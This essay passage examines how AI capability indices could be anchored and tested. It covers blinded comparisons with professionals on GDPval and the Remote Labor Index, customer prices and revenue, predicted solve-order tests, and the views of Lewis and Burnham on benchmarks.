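Using AI wastes time if its chance of success is below one in three. Above that, the time saved also depends on how long checking takes, which benchmarks don't measure. An expert who knows the code may do the task faster than average but still need the full 40 minutes to instruct the agent and check its work. The 2025 trial tested such experts, so its result doesn't apply to beginners or to people starting a new program.

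### Blinded comparison with professionals

To measure how much better one model is than another, an index needs reference points outside the benchmarks, as thermometers needed the freezing and boiling points of water. One possible reference point is the work of skilled people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human test-takers to the scale behind the ECI, but it notes that the experts had limited time and that a model at "Domain Expert" level has matched them only on closed-ended test questions.

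GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests models on pieces of work instead. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and completed them. Other professionals then compared the results with a model's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons.

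A 50% win rate means rough parity with a professional, and that meaning doesn't change when new models come out. But disagreement among graders distorts higher win rates by compressing the top of the scale. GDPval's human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Leaving ties aside, that is about the level of agreement expected if each grader picked the better piece 82% of the time. A model whose work was truly better on 90% of tasks would then win only about 76% of comparisons.

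Whether AI matches professionals also depends heavily on the type of work. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 complete freelance projects, from architecture to video animation, and counts those on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. When it came out, within weeks of GDPval, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The two benchmarks would have set very different "professional levels".

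The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer results of 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% (20) for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% (15) for GPT-5.5. The standard errors are about two percentage points, so Fable 5's lead is fairly clear, but the order of the other two could be due to chance. The newer models also had better scaffolds, which may account for part of the rise from 2.5%.

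All such benchmarks need a rule for choosing tasks. GDPval chooses fields by their share of GDP. Kan and colleagues think this is a mistake because the effects of AI are so uneven, and they prefer the fields where the strongest models are likely to matter most. Either rule is defensible, but the two weight a model's strengths differently.

The tasks may also be harder than ordinary work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes how bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks for the APEX-Agents benchmark. The tasks then went through several rounds of review, in which language models helped make them harder, and it is unclear how closely they still resemble the professionals' usual work.

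### What customers will pay

The amount customers will pay for a better model is another possible anchor, because money has a true zero and a unit everyone understands. Lewis prefers economic measures for roughly this reason. The price of an upgrade measures what it is worth to the buyer, which is often what people want to know, though it may not measure how much capability the upgrade adds.

But prices depend on competitors as well as on the product. Suppose the best model saves a firm $100 an hour and the second-best saves $90. The maker of the best model can charge at most $10 an hour more than its rival. If the rival's model improves until it saves $99, that premium drops to $1, although the best model is as good as before. The premium therefore measures the best model's lead over the next one, and intense competition can make a large general advance look almost worthless to sellers.

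Total spending has a different fault. It lags behind capability because companies need time to try a model, approve it and reorganise work around it, so this year's revenue partly reflects models from last year or earlier. Some customers also have no use for more capability. Kan and colleagues think Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its cost for many tasks. Spending on those tasks could stay flat while models kept improving.

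Economic measures can also disagree. Lewis points out that AI companies' revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is still hard to see. Programming habits may have changed abruptly when good coding agents arrived, but time horizons stayed on trend through that period. In Zhu's price index, the estimated relation between price and capability varied greatly with the choice of benchmarks.

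### The order in which models solve new tasks

Vaintrob suggested testing benchmarks by how well they predict the order in which models will master tasks. Researchers would choose tasks outside the index, use the index to predict which ones models will master first, and wait to see whether the prediction holds. The test needs no assumption about the gaps between scores, so it can check the ordering, which is the part of the index that ought to be reliable.

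Ten tasks make 45 pairs. If the predicted order is right for 36 of them and wrong for 9, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6. A random order would score at least that high less than 1% of the time. But if one new model solves six of the tasks at once, those six are tied, and the prediction can't be checked on the 15 pairs among them.

Ho made related forecasts in his study, giving a 10% chance that AI could move an article between websites without help, however slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. If someone made such forecasts for many tasks, they could also use the dates to test the gaps the index shows between those tasks and current models. AI should take about twice as long to manage a task that the index places twice as far above current models, provided that capability rises at a steady rate on that scale.

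Differences in how much attention tasks get can upset predictions of both the order in which models solve them and the dates. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, ten tries give it about a 10% chance and 500 tries give it more than 99%. Famous problems attract more tries, and companies train models for tasks that customers will pay for, so an obscure task may remain unsolved simply because nobody has worked on it.

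### Lewis and Burnham on what benchmarks are for

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, makes the case for benchmarks in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). Some of his questions are economic, such as whether AI can move from narrow tasks to messy, open-ended jobs. Others concern how AI systems work, such as whether they can learn from repeated attempts and how well training in one field carries over to another. Revenue would be a poor guide to the second group because many causes could produce the same sales.

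Burnham and Lewis partly agree. For a specific question, such as whether AI is a serious threat to cybersecurity, Lewis would consult benchmarks alongside reported incidents and insurance premiums. Burnham concedes that a faster rise in the ECI would be easier to interpret if the index measured something that translated directly into real-world effects. He hopes that an extra ECI point at the frontier might turn out to correspond to some amount of revenue.

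A firm could use a link between the ECI and revenue to forecast sales. Like the link with time horizons, though, it would not establish whether equal gaps in the ECI represent equal gaps in capability, because capability could follow revenue or its logarithm. Revenue and the ECI have also both risen for years, so a convincing test would have to compare models sold at the same time.

Lewis and Burnham differ most over how to summarise AI in general. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary, while Burnham calls trends in the ECI "very useful" for detecting an acceleration. Economic indicators are better for judging the effects AI has had so far. They help less with an unreleased model or a dangerous ability that nobody sells, because the economic evidence would appear only after the effects had arrived.

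Some of Burnham's questions also don't need an interval scale. One Epoch AI benchmark tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a long strategy board game repeatedly. They are fairly good at it from the start but have improved little, if at all, with practice. Steady improvement would show up as a rising line on any scale that kept the results in order.
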